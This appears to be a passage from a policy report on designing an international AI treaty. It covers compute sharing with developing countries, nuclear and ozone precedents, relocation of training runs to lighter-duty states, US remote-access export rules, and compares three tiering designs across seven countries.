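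The main complaint is that suppliers refuse to sell some technology. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear explosion. The leading exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. They restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology even to states that fully comply with the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, objects that a club of exporters is limiting a treaty right. The exporters answer that Article IV does not oblige anyone to make a particular sale, and that a plant for making reactor fuel can also make material for bombs.

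The exporters' answer is reasonable, but they undermined it in 2008 by exempting India from their main rule at the urging of the United States. India could then import reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. This made renunciation look like a poor deal for countries that had renounced nuclear weapons partly to get such trade.

Stauffacher sees Article IV as both a model and a warning for AI. He expects most countries to reject binding rules on extreme risks if the leaders seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". He thinks any promise of access must be "real, funded, and early".

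### What AI bargainers ask for, and what they are offered

The shortage of computing power is the most obvious grievance. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite a UN agency's finding that more than 150 countries have no data centres of the kind organisations use for AI work. They propose a single global framework with six annexes. One would set up common tests for frontier models, and another would link regional centres, shared computing, datasets in many languages, and a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. Putting both annexes in one instrument would let negotiators trade safety duties for access.

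Stauffacher also favours regional computing centres, arguing that no low- or middle-income country could pay for a frontier training run alone. He warns that donated hardware is useless without electricity, internet connections and engineers, and says donors should finance all of these together. His other proposals include funding open models such as Apertus through development banks, and negotiating computing time for developing countries at data centres elsewhere.

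In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for a Global Fund on AI, more open-source AI and mandatory technology transfer. Mandatory transfer goes further than the voluntary finance that the Group of 77 requested. American companies would fight this demand hardest, since it could require them to share their most valuable trade secrets.

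The UN has so far provided mainly places to discuss these demands. General Assembly resolution 79/325 of August 2025 created a scientific panel and the annual Global Dialogue. Camelli and de Mooij note that the Dialogue does not negotiate treaties and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the summary of the first meeting includes calls for more investment in computing, data and skills. The next meeting is in May 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for $3 billion for the Global Fund, but his request does not oblige anyone to pay.

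More help comes from outside the UN. Chinese companies publish the parameters of several of their leading models, which any country can use. In July 2025, the United States started a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. Both are useful to recipients, but either government could reverse its policy, and neither policy requires recipients to accept safety duties in a treaty.

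Guaranteed access to the most capable models gets less attention in these proposals than chips and funds, although it may be the cheapest of the three for the leaders to provide. A developer that already serves millions of customers could also serve government laboratories in Ghana at little extra cost.

### Why an AI treaty can't just pay incremental costs

The ozone formula would pay most lower-tier states very little. A country like Chile might need one part-time official and an occasional inspection to comply with the duties above. The ozone fund gives $135,000 to each of the countries that use the least HFC for repairs, to help them meet their first reduction target, and an AI fund might pay a similar amount.

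The larger loss is the chance to build a frontier industry later. The ozone fund can compensate a chemical plant for lost profits because the plant exists and has accounts. Nobody can say what Chile would have earned from an AI company it might have had in 2035, and every government would have a reason to exaggerate its loss. Access to models makes more sense as compensation than money does, because it replaces part of what the country gives up. If Chilean hospitals and companies can use models about as good as those a Chilean developer would have built, Chile loses much less by not having one.

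A small compliance fund would also be worth having, because the part-time official still needs a salary. Duties such as staffing an office could wait until that money arrives, as category C duties do in the WTO's customs agreement, but the ban on hosting large uninspected training runs should apply even before then.

### Help that moves its recipient up a tier

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund reduces harm to the ozone layer directly when it helps a factory switch to a safer refrigerant. An AI treaty would restrict chips and model parameters, among other things, so giving them away could create the risk that the treaty is meant to prevent. In this respect, a closer precedent is the reactor Canada supplied to India, which produced the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

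How serious this is depends on the amounts. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the $3 billion that Guterres wants would buy 96,000 of them. In one country, that would almost reach the example threshold of 100,000 used above. More plausibly, a fund would spend half its money on chips and divide them among ten regional centres, giving each one 4,800. At 40 percent of peak speed, one centre would need

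- about 20 months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model;
- about six days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft.

Sharing on this scale is therefore compatible with a treaty on frontier models, but under the MIRI limits every centre would need constant monitoring. Stauffacher's proposals are consistent on this point because he wants binding rules to start only at 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

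A regional centre also complicates assigning tiers by the number of installed chips. If twenty African countries shared 110,000 chips in Kenya, this test would put Kenya in the heavier tier and the other nineteen in the lightest, although all twenty used the chips. Kenya might then refuse to host the centre. The parties could solve this by leaving shared chips out of Kenya's total and inspecting the centre from its first day. The IAEA's item-specific agreements similarly cover the listed facilities regardless of what else the state has.

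Adapting an existing model takes far less computing. Suppose a university trains the largest version of Apertus on another billion tokens of text in Amharic:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do this kind of adaptation in about 18 hours, and the MIRI draft does not require anyone to register a cluster that small. Stauffacher argues that such adaptation brings most of the benefits for development at a fraction of the cost, which seems right for uses such as farming advice and translation. But the same method can also remove a model's safeguards, often with much less text. So for open models, the safety decision comes before publication, when the developer can still test what the model would do if someone misused it.

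Research on nuclear aid gives some idea of the longer-term risk. In 2009 the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more damaging. If both are right, assistance makes weapons more tempting, but the inspections and trade that accompany it can offset much of this effect. That favours sharing chips under inspection. It gives less support for publishing model parameters, because publication brings neither inspections nor trade.

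### Access that a supplier can switch off

The forms of access differ in how much control the supplier keeps:

| What the recipient gets | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the supplier see how it is used? | Does it raise the recipient's chip count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| use of a model on the supplier's computers | yes | largely | no |
| rented chips in another country | yes | partly | no |
| chips on its own territory | not easily | only through inspection | yes |
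| a copy of a model's parameters | no | no | no |

A copy of a model's parameters can add more to a country's capabilities than several thousand chips would, but it would not change the country's tier under a treaty that sorts states by how many chips they have. Such a treaty would need a separate rule on which models developers may release or transfer.

Suppliers have good reasons to prefer hosted access, which lets them refuse dangerous requests, look for patterns of misuse and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. They have few options after a transfer. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India after India's 1974 nuclear test, but the reactor it had supplied ran until 2010.

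For recipients, hosted access is cheap and always up to date, but it makes them dependent. The United States agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear power station, then stopped after Congress tightened the export rules in 1978, and India had to turn to France. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of European sanctions that India had not adopted. Microsoft restored the service within days, after Nayara went to court. War can also interrupt service. Stauffacher describes strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 that disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

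A recipient would take a considerable risk if it gave up its own frontier ambitions in return for access that one foreign government could quickly end. If that happened, the recipient would have lost years in which it could have trained engineers and built data centres, while the supplier would still have its models. Giving the recipient the parameters of frontier models would remove that risk, but the supplier could then do nothing if the recipient misused them or let them be stolen.

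A treaty could make hosted access harder to withdraw without giving the technology away. It could allow a supplier to suspend a dangerous user immediately, but require a finding by the treaty's council before the supplier cut off a whole country. Donors and recipients could share control of that decision, as they share control of the ozone fund. The treaty could also entitle each recipient to service from both an American and a Chinese supplier, so that a dispute with one would not end all its access.

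A further precedent is the reserve of low-enriched uranium that the IAEA has kept in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country in good standing can buy from the reserve if its normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI version could hold chips and a capable model at a site controlled by an international body, and serve any country that a supplier had cut off without a finding against that country. But unlike uranium, which keeps for decades, a model can fall well behind the frontier within a year, so the leading developers would have to keep replacing it. A government that wanted to put pressure on a country could start by delaying the next replacement.

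## Shifting AI work to states with lighter duties

Computing capacity in a lower-tier country can serve that country's hospitals and universities, but it can also attract foreign developers who want to escape the duties of the top tier. If duties differ by place and the work can move, some of it will go where the duties are lightest, and the treaty will achieve less than it appears to. Economists call this leakage, and in climate policy they measure it with a ratio:

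leakage rate = increase outside the heavier tier ÷ reduction inside it

Suppose countries in the heavier tier cut their emissions by 100 tonnes and other countries emit 30 tonnes more as a result. The leakage rate is 30 percent, and global emissions fall by 70 tonnes. A rate above 100 percent means the policy increases global emissions, which can happen if production moves to dirtier factories.

A low leakage rate is less reassuring for AI. If a treaty ends ten dangerous training runs in the top tier and one of them restarts abroad, leakage is only 10 percent, but that one run might cause a disaster.

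### Leakage under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol is a useful test because it limited the emissions of richer countries but not those of China and India. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2011) reports that simulations mostly predicted leakage rates between 5 and 40 percent, though one went as high as 130 percent. The paper then tries to measure the leakage that actually occurred.

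They estimated the carbon dioxide embodied in trade between 40 countries, in 12 industries, from 1995 to 2007. The figure for an imported car, for instance, includes emissions from making its steel. They then compared pairs of countries, which let them control for changes that affected all of a country's trade in a given year. If Kyoto caused leakage, Germany's carbon imports from China, which had no target, should have grown faster after ratification than its carbon imports from France, which had one.

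Aichele and Felbermayr found that a committed country's carbon imports from an uncommitted one were about 8 percent higher than they would have been without Kyoto. Eight of the industries showed a clear increase, of 8 to 24 percent, with the largest increases in carbon-intensive ones such as metals and paper.

The 8 percent figure drops to 2 percent when the calculation uses changes over time instead of levels, and to 3 percent without China and the former communist countries. Much of the average also comes from Eastern European countries, whose Kyoto targets required almost no effort and which were adopting the European Union's stricter environmental laws at the time. The figure is not a leakage rate, since calculating one would also require knowing how much the committed countries had cut their own emissions.

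*Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), by the same two economists, estimated that cut. To separate Kyoto's effect from other causes, they used membership of the International Criminal Court, which presumably reflects a government's willingness to join treaties and has little to do with its emissions. Kyoto commitments reduced domestic emissions by about 7 percent but did not reduce countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes. If that is right, leakage cancelled out roughly all of the saving.

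Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, dispute that Kyoto reduced emissions at all in the countries with targets. They argue that emissions in countries with and without targets were already on different paths before Kyoto, so a simple comparison attributes old differences to the treaty. They instead compared each of 15 Western countries with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of American states or of countries without targets that had followed the same emissions path beforehand. None of the 15 then emitted significantly less than its twin. The method did detect the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions, so it can find large changes, but it could easily miss a cut of a few percent in a single country.

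If Kyoto barely reduced emissions, it can have shifted few of them abroad, and the extra carbon imports probably had another cause, such as the growth of Chinese industry. The evidence therefore supports some leakage through trade but is too weak for a confident estimate of its size. The European Union considered the risk serious enough to charge for the carbon content of some imports from 2026, a policy that World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* discusses.

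### Ships that change flag

A shipowner can change the law that governs a ship without moving the ship or the business. A ship is subject mainly to the law of the state where it is registered, and many states register ships for foreign owners, an arrangement called a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 percent of the world's shipping capacity, though few of the owners are based there. The companies that run the Liberian and Marshallese registries have their offices in Virginia.

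The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. In the 1999 *Saiga* case, the convention's tribunal held that other states can't refuse to recognise a ship's nationality just because the link is weak.

Port inspections worked better than disputes about a ship's link to its flag state. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker, spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil off Brittany. Four years later, European maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, whatever their flag, and detain the dangerous ones. The main treaty on pollution from ships also requires its parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own. Liberia and the Marshall Islands now do well in the European inspections, partly because shipowners avoid flags that make detention more likely.

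An AI developer can similarly set up a subsidiary in a lower-tier country while its owners and engineers stay where they are. The nearest equivalents of ports are the places where it buys chips and sells its services. However, a developer that trained a model only for its own use would need to buy chips but not sell services.

### An illegal chemical in eastern China

The Montreal Protocol's best-known violation was the secret production in China of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam. By 2010 developing countries also had to stop making CFC-11, so China no longer had a lighter duty that could attract production.

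In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA reported that CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been declining only half as fast since 2012 as before. The team inferred that somebody was emitting about 13,000 tonnes more a year, probably in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then questioned foam companies in ten Chinese provinces, and 18 companies admitted using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

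In 2019 a second team compared wind patterns with readings from two measuring stations, on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and traced about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the producers. By 2019 emissions from the region had returned to their level before the increase.

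The illegal production went on for five or six years before anyone reported it, and scientists could trace only 40 to 60 percent of the increase in emissions because few monitoring stations were downwind of other possible sources. An illegal AI training run could finish long before such a slow investigation found anything. More encouragingly, the Chinese government enforced an existing ban at home after foreigners published evidence of violations.

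### How quickly AI work can move

A new data centre usually takes a year or more to build and connect to the grid, and even the unusually fast Memphis project took four months to install its chips. But AI work can move to an existing data centre in hours. The files needed to resume training a trillion-parameter model might total 16 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under four hours. The developer's main problem is finding enough free chips at the destination.

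American export controls on China show how fast a market for advanced AI chips can grow. As the controls tightened in the early 2020s, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies could not buy the chips but could apparently rent time on them abroad. UDN reported in January 2026 that such rental had become a common way to get computing power and was speeding up data-centre construction in the region. The share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8 to 22 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, although a billing address does not show where the chips went.

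These companies moved because they could not buy the chips, not to avoid safety rules. But a developer facing a ban on large training runs would have at least as strong a motive to move, and it could use the same data centres.

The United States responded with the rule of November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, more than a set amount of computing capacity. National Law Review puts the limit at about 758 H100s. At the speeds used above, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only 38 days to complete one of 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft. A treaty with a low threshold is much more exposed to relocation, because a developer can rent a few hundred chips in many countries but 100,000 in very few.

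### A minimum duty for every tier

The simplest remedy is the common minimum proposed earlier, with the same core duties for every party. Drafters can choose those duties by comparing what a developer would save by moving with what the move would cost. If top-tier paperwork costs $5 million per training run and moving the run abroad costs $20 million, nobody would move to avoid the paperwork. But if the top tier banned the run, or delayed it by six months while a rival caught up, moving would be well worth $20 million. Reporting duties can therefore differ between tiers without causing much relocation, while bans and long approval procedures need to be the same everywhere.

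This would add little work for a country with no large cluster, but a country hoping to attract data centres with looser rules would lose that advantage. The loss could matter to a small country. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, for comparison, earn useful income from registering foreign-owned ships.

### Duties that follow the developer

The top-tier states could also make their own companies obey the same rules abroad, under the nationality rule described earlier. The host state would have no extra administrative work, but a foreign government's law would apply inside its data centres, and the host might learn little about what that government found there. It could also lose customers who came for its lighter rules.

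The weakness of tying duties to a developer's nationality is that the developer can change it. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. To prevent this kind of escape, the American rule requires checks on who directly or indirectly owns or controls a data centre's customers. A treaty could do the same, but a Kenyan start-up might then face top-tier duties because an American company had bought most of its shares. An ownership test also would not cover engineers who left a leading company and founded a new one in a lower-tier state with local money.

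### Duties on chip sellers and cloud providers

Few companies sell advanced chips, so their governments can reach developers almost anywhere. Under the November rule, a seller must obtain the foreign data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre refuses, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. The rule can also apply to chips already installed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre needs permission if it later starts providing the restricted access.

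The legal basis for US restrictions on remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. The Commerce Department had previously said that renting out computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A bill to give the department clear authority over remote access passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but had not passed the Senate by mid-November.

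The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States. If a Chinese company lost access to 1,000 chips in Malaysia, the rule would not stop it from renting the same number in Texas. A treaty would have to cover data centres in supplier countries too. It would also need to include China as a supplier, or buyers could turn to Chinese chips.

Host countries bear much of the burden. The rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excluded buyers with American headquarters or an American parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. Companies had 90 days to obtain a licence for some existing arrangements with Chinese customers, but it was unclear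 which arrangements qualified (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing*, 2026). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

The abandoned American rule of January 2025 took a harsher approach. It would have let approved companies build data centres around the world, but only if they kept at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). They could have put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. This would have limited relocation very effectively, but a country outside the group would have faced the same ceiling even if it had allowed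 every inspection requested. Under a treaty, a supplier's duties should depend on what a customer does with the chips and whether the host country allows inspections, so that host countries have a reason to cooperate.

### Trade limits with non-parties

None of these duties binds a country that stays outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

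Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol deals with this problem through trade. Parties had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They later banned imports from non-parties of listed products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Parties also had to discourage exports of technology for making the chemicals. A company that moved to a non-party would therefore lose most of its customers and some of its suppliers.

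The trade restrictions seem to have worked partly by persuading states to join. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and refrigerators, joined in 1992. Taiwan, which could not join, followed the controls anyway. The effect of the trade restrictions is hard to separate from that of the ozone fund, but Taiwan could not draw on the fund.

For AI, the equivalent would be a ban on supplying non-parties with advanced chips, rented computing and the machines that make chips. Scher and colleagues propose export controls of this kind, with sanctions where the controls are not enough. A ban on exports would be easier to enforce than a ban on imports. In 1993 the ozone treaty's parties decided that it was not feasible to ban imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. Customs officers would have the same trouble with software written by an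 illegally trained model.

Lower-tier parties would lose customers and suppliers in countries outside the treaty, but they would be protected from competitors there that face looser rules. Countries outside the treaty would lose the most, because a country that could not buy chips would have little choice but to join. That pressure would be easier to defend if joining brought the guaranteed access discussed above.

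The ozone treaty also let its parties permit trade with a non-party if they found that it fully complied with the controls and had submitted its data. An AI treaty would need a similar clause for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but cannot join most treaties. The drafters would have to word the clause so that China could accept it.

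## Three tier designs applied to seven states

A list, a numerical test and a rule about activities are easier to compare when applied to real countries. The example below applies one design of each kind to the United States, China, France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, Switzerland and Kenya. Its thresholds are invented for illustration, and it is not a proposal.

### What is known about the seven

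No official count of AI chips by country exists, so the national totals are estimates. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* attributes 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Applied to the world total, those shares would give the United States roughly 11 million H100-equivalents and China 1.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, though some of their chips are abroad.

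China's total is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's capacity, which implies a total of about 2 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives 2.8 million, but that includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely.

For the other five, public sources cover only part of the total:

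- In **France**, Mistral had a cluster of 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips running by mid-2026, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026). Each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so the cluster equals about 35,000 H100s.
- In the **Emirates**, Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips and American licences for 60,400 more. Together these equal about 26,000 H100s.
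- **South Korea** had about 65,000 AI chips of various types in October 2025, according to press reports at the time.
- **Switzerland** has 10,752 chips in its public supercomputer Alps, each roughly equal to an H100.
- **Kenya** has around 19 data centres of all kinds, according to Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, but no published count of AI chips.

Models are easier to assign to countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) credits each system to the country of its main organisation, and the table below does the same.

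Of the seven states, only France signed the Paris declaration, and only Kenya and the Emirates endorsed the September call at its launch. President Trump had by then come out strongly against AI safety measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

| State | AI chips on its territory (H100-equivalents) | Main owners | Largest domestic training run with a known figure | Position on international rules |
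|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 11 million, January 2026 (estimate from Epoch AI's shares) | large American cloud companies | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 3, 2025 (estimate); later runs unknown | signed neither text; holds talks with China |
| China | 1.5 to 2 million, around January 2026 (estimate from Epoch AI) | Chinese companies and public bodies, shares unknown | 7.8 × 10²⁴, Qwen2.5, 2024 (calculated); later runs unknown | signed neither text; has its own Global AI Governance Initiative |
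| France | at least 35,000, mid-2026 (Air Street Press); total unknown | Mistral, others unknown | about 2 × 10²⁵, Mistral Large 2, 2024 (Epoch AI's rough estimate) | hosted and signed the Paris declaration |
| United Arab Emirates | about 26,000 held or licensed by Microsoft, late 2025; total unknown | Microsoft, others unknown | 3.8 × 10²⁴, Falcon 180B, 2023 (calculated) | endorsed the September call |
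| South Korea | about 65,000 chips, not converted, October 2025 | Korean companies and the state, shares unknown | 2.7 × 10²⁴, LG's EXAONE 4.0, 2025 (calculated) | signed neither text; its own law sets safety duties above 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Switzerland | at least 10,752, 2024; total unknown | a public university, ETH Zurich | 6.3 × 10²⁴, Apertus, 2025 (calculated) | signed neither text; signed the Council of Europe convention in 2025 |
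| Kenya | unknown | unknown | none known above 10²³ | endorsed the September call |

Even a signature is weak evidence of what a government would accept. The French version of the Paris declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the results the signatories want immediately. The same sentence in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits verification. All six governments have therefore endorsed incident reporting, but it is unclear whether they all regard inspection as urgent.

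### The parameters and the result

**The frozen list** puts a state in the heavier tier if, by 1 January 2025, its developers had published a language model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest published model. No state can join or leave that tier later.

**The compute test** puts a state in the heavier tier if at least 100,000 H100-equivalents are on its territory, whoever owns or uses them.

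**The training rule** gives every party the same duties for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, rather than sorting states into tiers. The state hosting the run must report it and admit inspectors, and the developer's home state must require the developer to test the model.

| | Frozen list | Compute test | Training rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | heavier | heavier | duties apply |
| China | heavier | heavier | duties probably apply |
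| France | lighter | lighter on confirmed chips | duties probably apply |
| United Arab Emirates | lighter | lighter on confirmed chips | no known run |
| South Korea | lighter | lighter on confirmed chips | no known run |
| Switzerland | lighter | lighter | no known run |
| Kenya | lighter | lighter | no known run |
| **Safety rules** | heavier: test frontier models before release; both tiers: host no large run without inspection | as for the list | test the model before release |
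| **Reporting** | heavier: quarterly, with notice of large runs; lighter: yearly | as for the list | notice before the run, test results afterwards |
| **Inspection** | heavier: regular visits, constant monitoring of the largest sites; lighter: when records conflict, plus a few random visits | as for the list | at the site during the run |

The evidence for China's entry under the training rule is thin, because its largest run with published figures is below 10²⁵ FLOP. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that assumes the United States has about 16 times as much training compute. Dividing Grok 3's figure by 16 gives 2.5 × 10²⁵. This estimate applies a second-hand ratio to an old model, but the entry is probably right because Chinese developers have released several stronger models since Qwen2.5.

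On confirmed figures, the frozen list and the compute test put the same states in the heavier tier, but their results would diverge as new data centres open. The two states with the heaviest obligations under every design have signed neither text, while Kenya and the Emirates, which endorsed the September call, would have light obligations for now.

### The Emirates as a host

The frozen list and the compute test differ most in how they would classify the Emirates. At its planned 5 gigawatts, the Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 3.5 million H100s, more than any of the estimates above for all of China. The frozen list would keep the Emirates in the lighter tier even then, while the compute test would move them up once the campus's first stage, with roughly 140,000 H100s, was running.

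Under the training rule, obligations would depend on how the campus's tenants used the chips. If an American company used them only to answer its customers' questions, the Emirates would have no extra obligations. If the company trained a frontier model there, the Emirates would have to report the run and admit inspectors, and the United States would have to make the company test the model.

The training rule would work badly at this site without a count of chips, even though it looks the most precise of the three. At 40 percent of peak speed, 140,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two days, so inspectors who heard about the run on its first day might arrive after it had finished. They would need either long notice or a permanent post at the campus, and they would have to know where the chips are to decide where to put permanent posts.

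Inspectors would still need the operators' customer records, because the owners of chips often aren't the ones using them. Most frontier developers train on chips they don't own, according to Epoch AI. The Emirati developer of Falcon 180B, for example, rented its chips from Amazon.

A real list from the same month as the frozen one was soon out of date. The American export rule of January 2025, which ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* discusses, sorted importing countries into three tiers. France and South Korea were in the most favoured tier, the Emirates, Switzerland and Kenya faced ceilings on their imports, and China faced the strictest controls. By May the new administration had abandoned the rule and was backing the Abu Dhabi campus, so the Emirates had gone from a restricted buyer to a preferred host in four months.

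### France and South Korea

France's one strong developer, Mistral, is missing from the frozen list because it did not disclose its token count. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Mistral Large 2 used about half the compute of the largest published model at the time, far above the required tenth. The parties could correct this mistake if the list were open, but with a frozen list France would benefit from it permanently.

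The training rule would probably apply to France already. It would change little for Mistral, which European law regulates at the same threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the French government would have a new duty to admit foreign inspectors. Mistral's cluster could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in just over a week and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve weeks.

South Korea could face heavy duties under the compute test without having trained a frontier model. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that the country would get more than 260,000 of its Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 600,000 H100s. Up to 150,000 of them were for Samsung, SK and Hyundai, largely for use in chip factories, robots and cars. Inspectors would visit carmakers even though LG's largest known training run was only about a quarter of the training rule's threshold. A treaty could reduce this burden by exempting clusters shown to do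 work other than frontier training, but someone would have to keep checking that their use hadn't changed.

The timing is also uncertain. Air Street Press found that just under 5 percent of the chips in its tracked pipeline of recent Nvidia systems were running and roughly 80 percent had only been announced, so South Korea might cross the line this year or several years from now.

Middle powers could also pool their chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies with substantial AI industries build frontier models together. If four countries each contributed 75,000 chips, the partnership would have 300,000. No member would reach 100,000, so the compute test would leave all four in the lighter tier while they trained a frontier model. The training rule handles this better because it counts the whole run.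 Drafters could close the gap in the compute test by counting a shared project as one state.

### Switzerland and its open model

All three designs currently treat Switzerland lightly, although its open model Apertus used more training compute than the largest known runs in the Emirates or South Korea. The model's openness doesn't change this result, but it does affect how useful each duty would be. A reporting duty would add little because the details it would require from a secretive developer are already public for Apertus. The duty to test before release matters more for Apertus than for a model that its developer can switch off, because nobody can withdraw the published parameters.

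The compute test would also take effect late. If ETH Zurich gave all of Alps to one project, the machine could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 27 days. Switzerland would then have a model above the European threshold for systemic risk but still be almost 90,000 chips short of the heavier tier. The training rule would cover that run, though the run is unlikely because the university shares Alps with scientists in many fields.

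### Kenya as a user

Kenya has only the minimum obligations under every design, which seems right for a country whose known AI work mostly adapts foreign models. In 2023, Jacaranda Health, a non-profit in Nairobi, adapted a version of Meta's Llama to Swahili. The adaptation took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the training rule's threshold.

Yet faults in models from other countries can harm Kenyans, and none of the three designs helps their government deal with this. The September call that Kenya endorsed, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, includes a request for all regions to have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A treaty could meet part of this request with little effort by giving every party the safety-test results and incident reports for models on sale in its territory.

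Kenya may become a host of AI compute as well as a user. In May 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a data centre there that would start at 100 megawatts and might grow to a gigawatt. The first stage could run about 70,000 H100s. A second stage of the same size would put Kenya in the heavier tier of the compute test, but its government would have no more inspectors.

### Changing one number tenfold

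The table shows which states would be in the heavier tier, or would owe duties under the training rule, if each design's number were ten times lower or higher.

| Design | Ten times lower | As above | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen list (share of the largest model) | 1 percent: United States, China, France, Emirates, South Korea | 10 percent: United States, China | 100 percent: United States |
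| Compute test (chips) | 10,000: everyone except Kenya, with the Emirates probable | 100,000: United States, China | 1 million: United States, China |
| Training rule (FLOP) | 10²⁴: everyone except Kenya | 10²⁵: United States, probably China and France | 10²⁶: United States, China unknown |

Lowering the thresholds moves four states into the heavier tier under the compute test and three under the training rule or the frozen list. Switzerland's move is the easiest to reverse, since Alps is only 752 chips above the lower limit and ETH Zurich could return the country to the lighter tier by switching off 7 percent of the machine's chips. Raising the compute threshold moves no states. Negotiators could set it anywhere from 100,000 to about a million without changing today's result, which leaves them plenty of room to compromise.

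The room under a fixed threshold will not last, because the world's stock of AI computing capacity is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. At that rate it would grow tenfold in about two years and one month, and a threshold of 100,000 chips would then be as low, relative to the world total, as 10,000 is now.

The choice of data can matter as much as the threshold. Abecassis and colleagues count 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and 231,000 in China for October 2025, about a tenth and a seventh, respectively, of the January figures in the first table. They use data on known clusters, which the Federal Reserve (2026) says give only lower bounds for China, while the January figures start from estimates of chip sales. With a threshold of a million chips, the cluster data would put China in the lighter tier.

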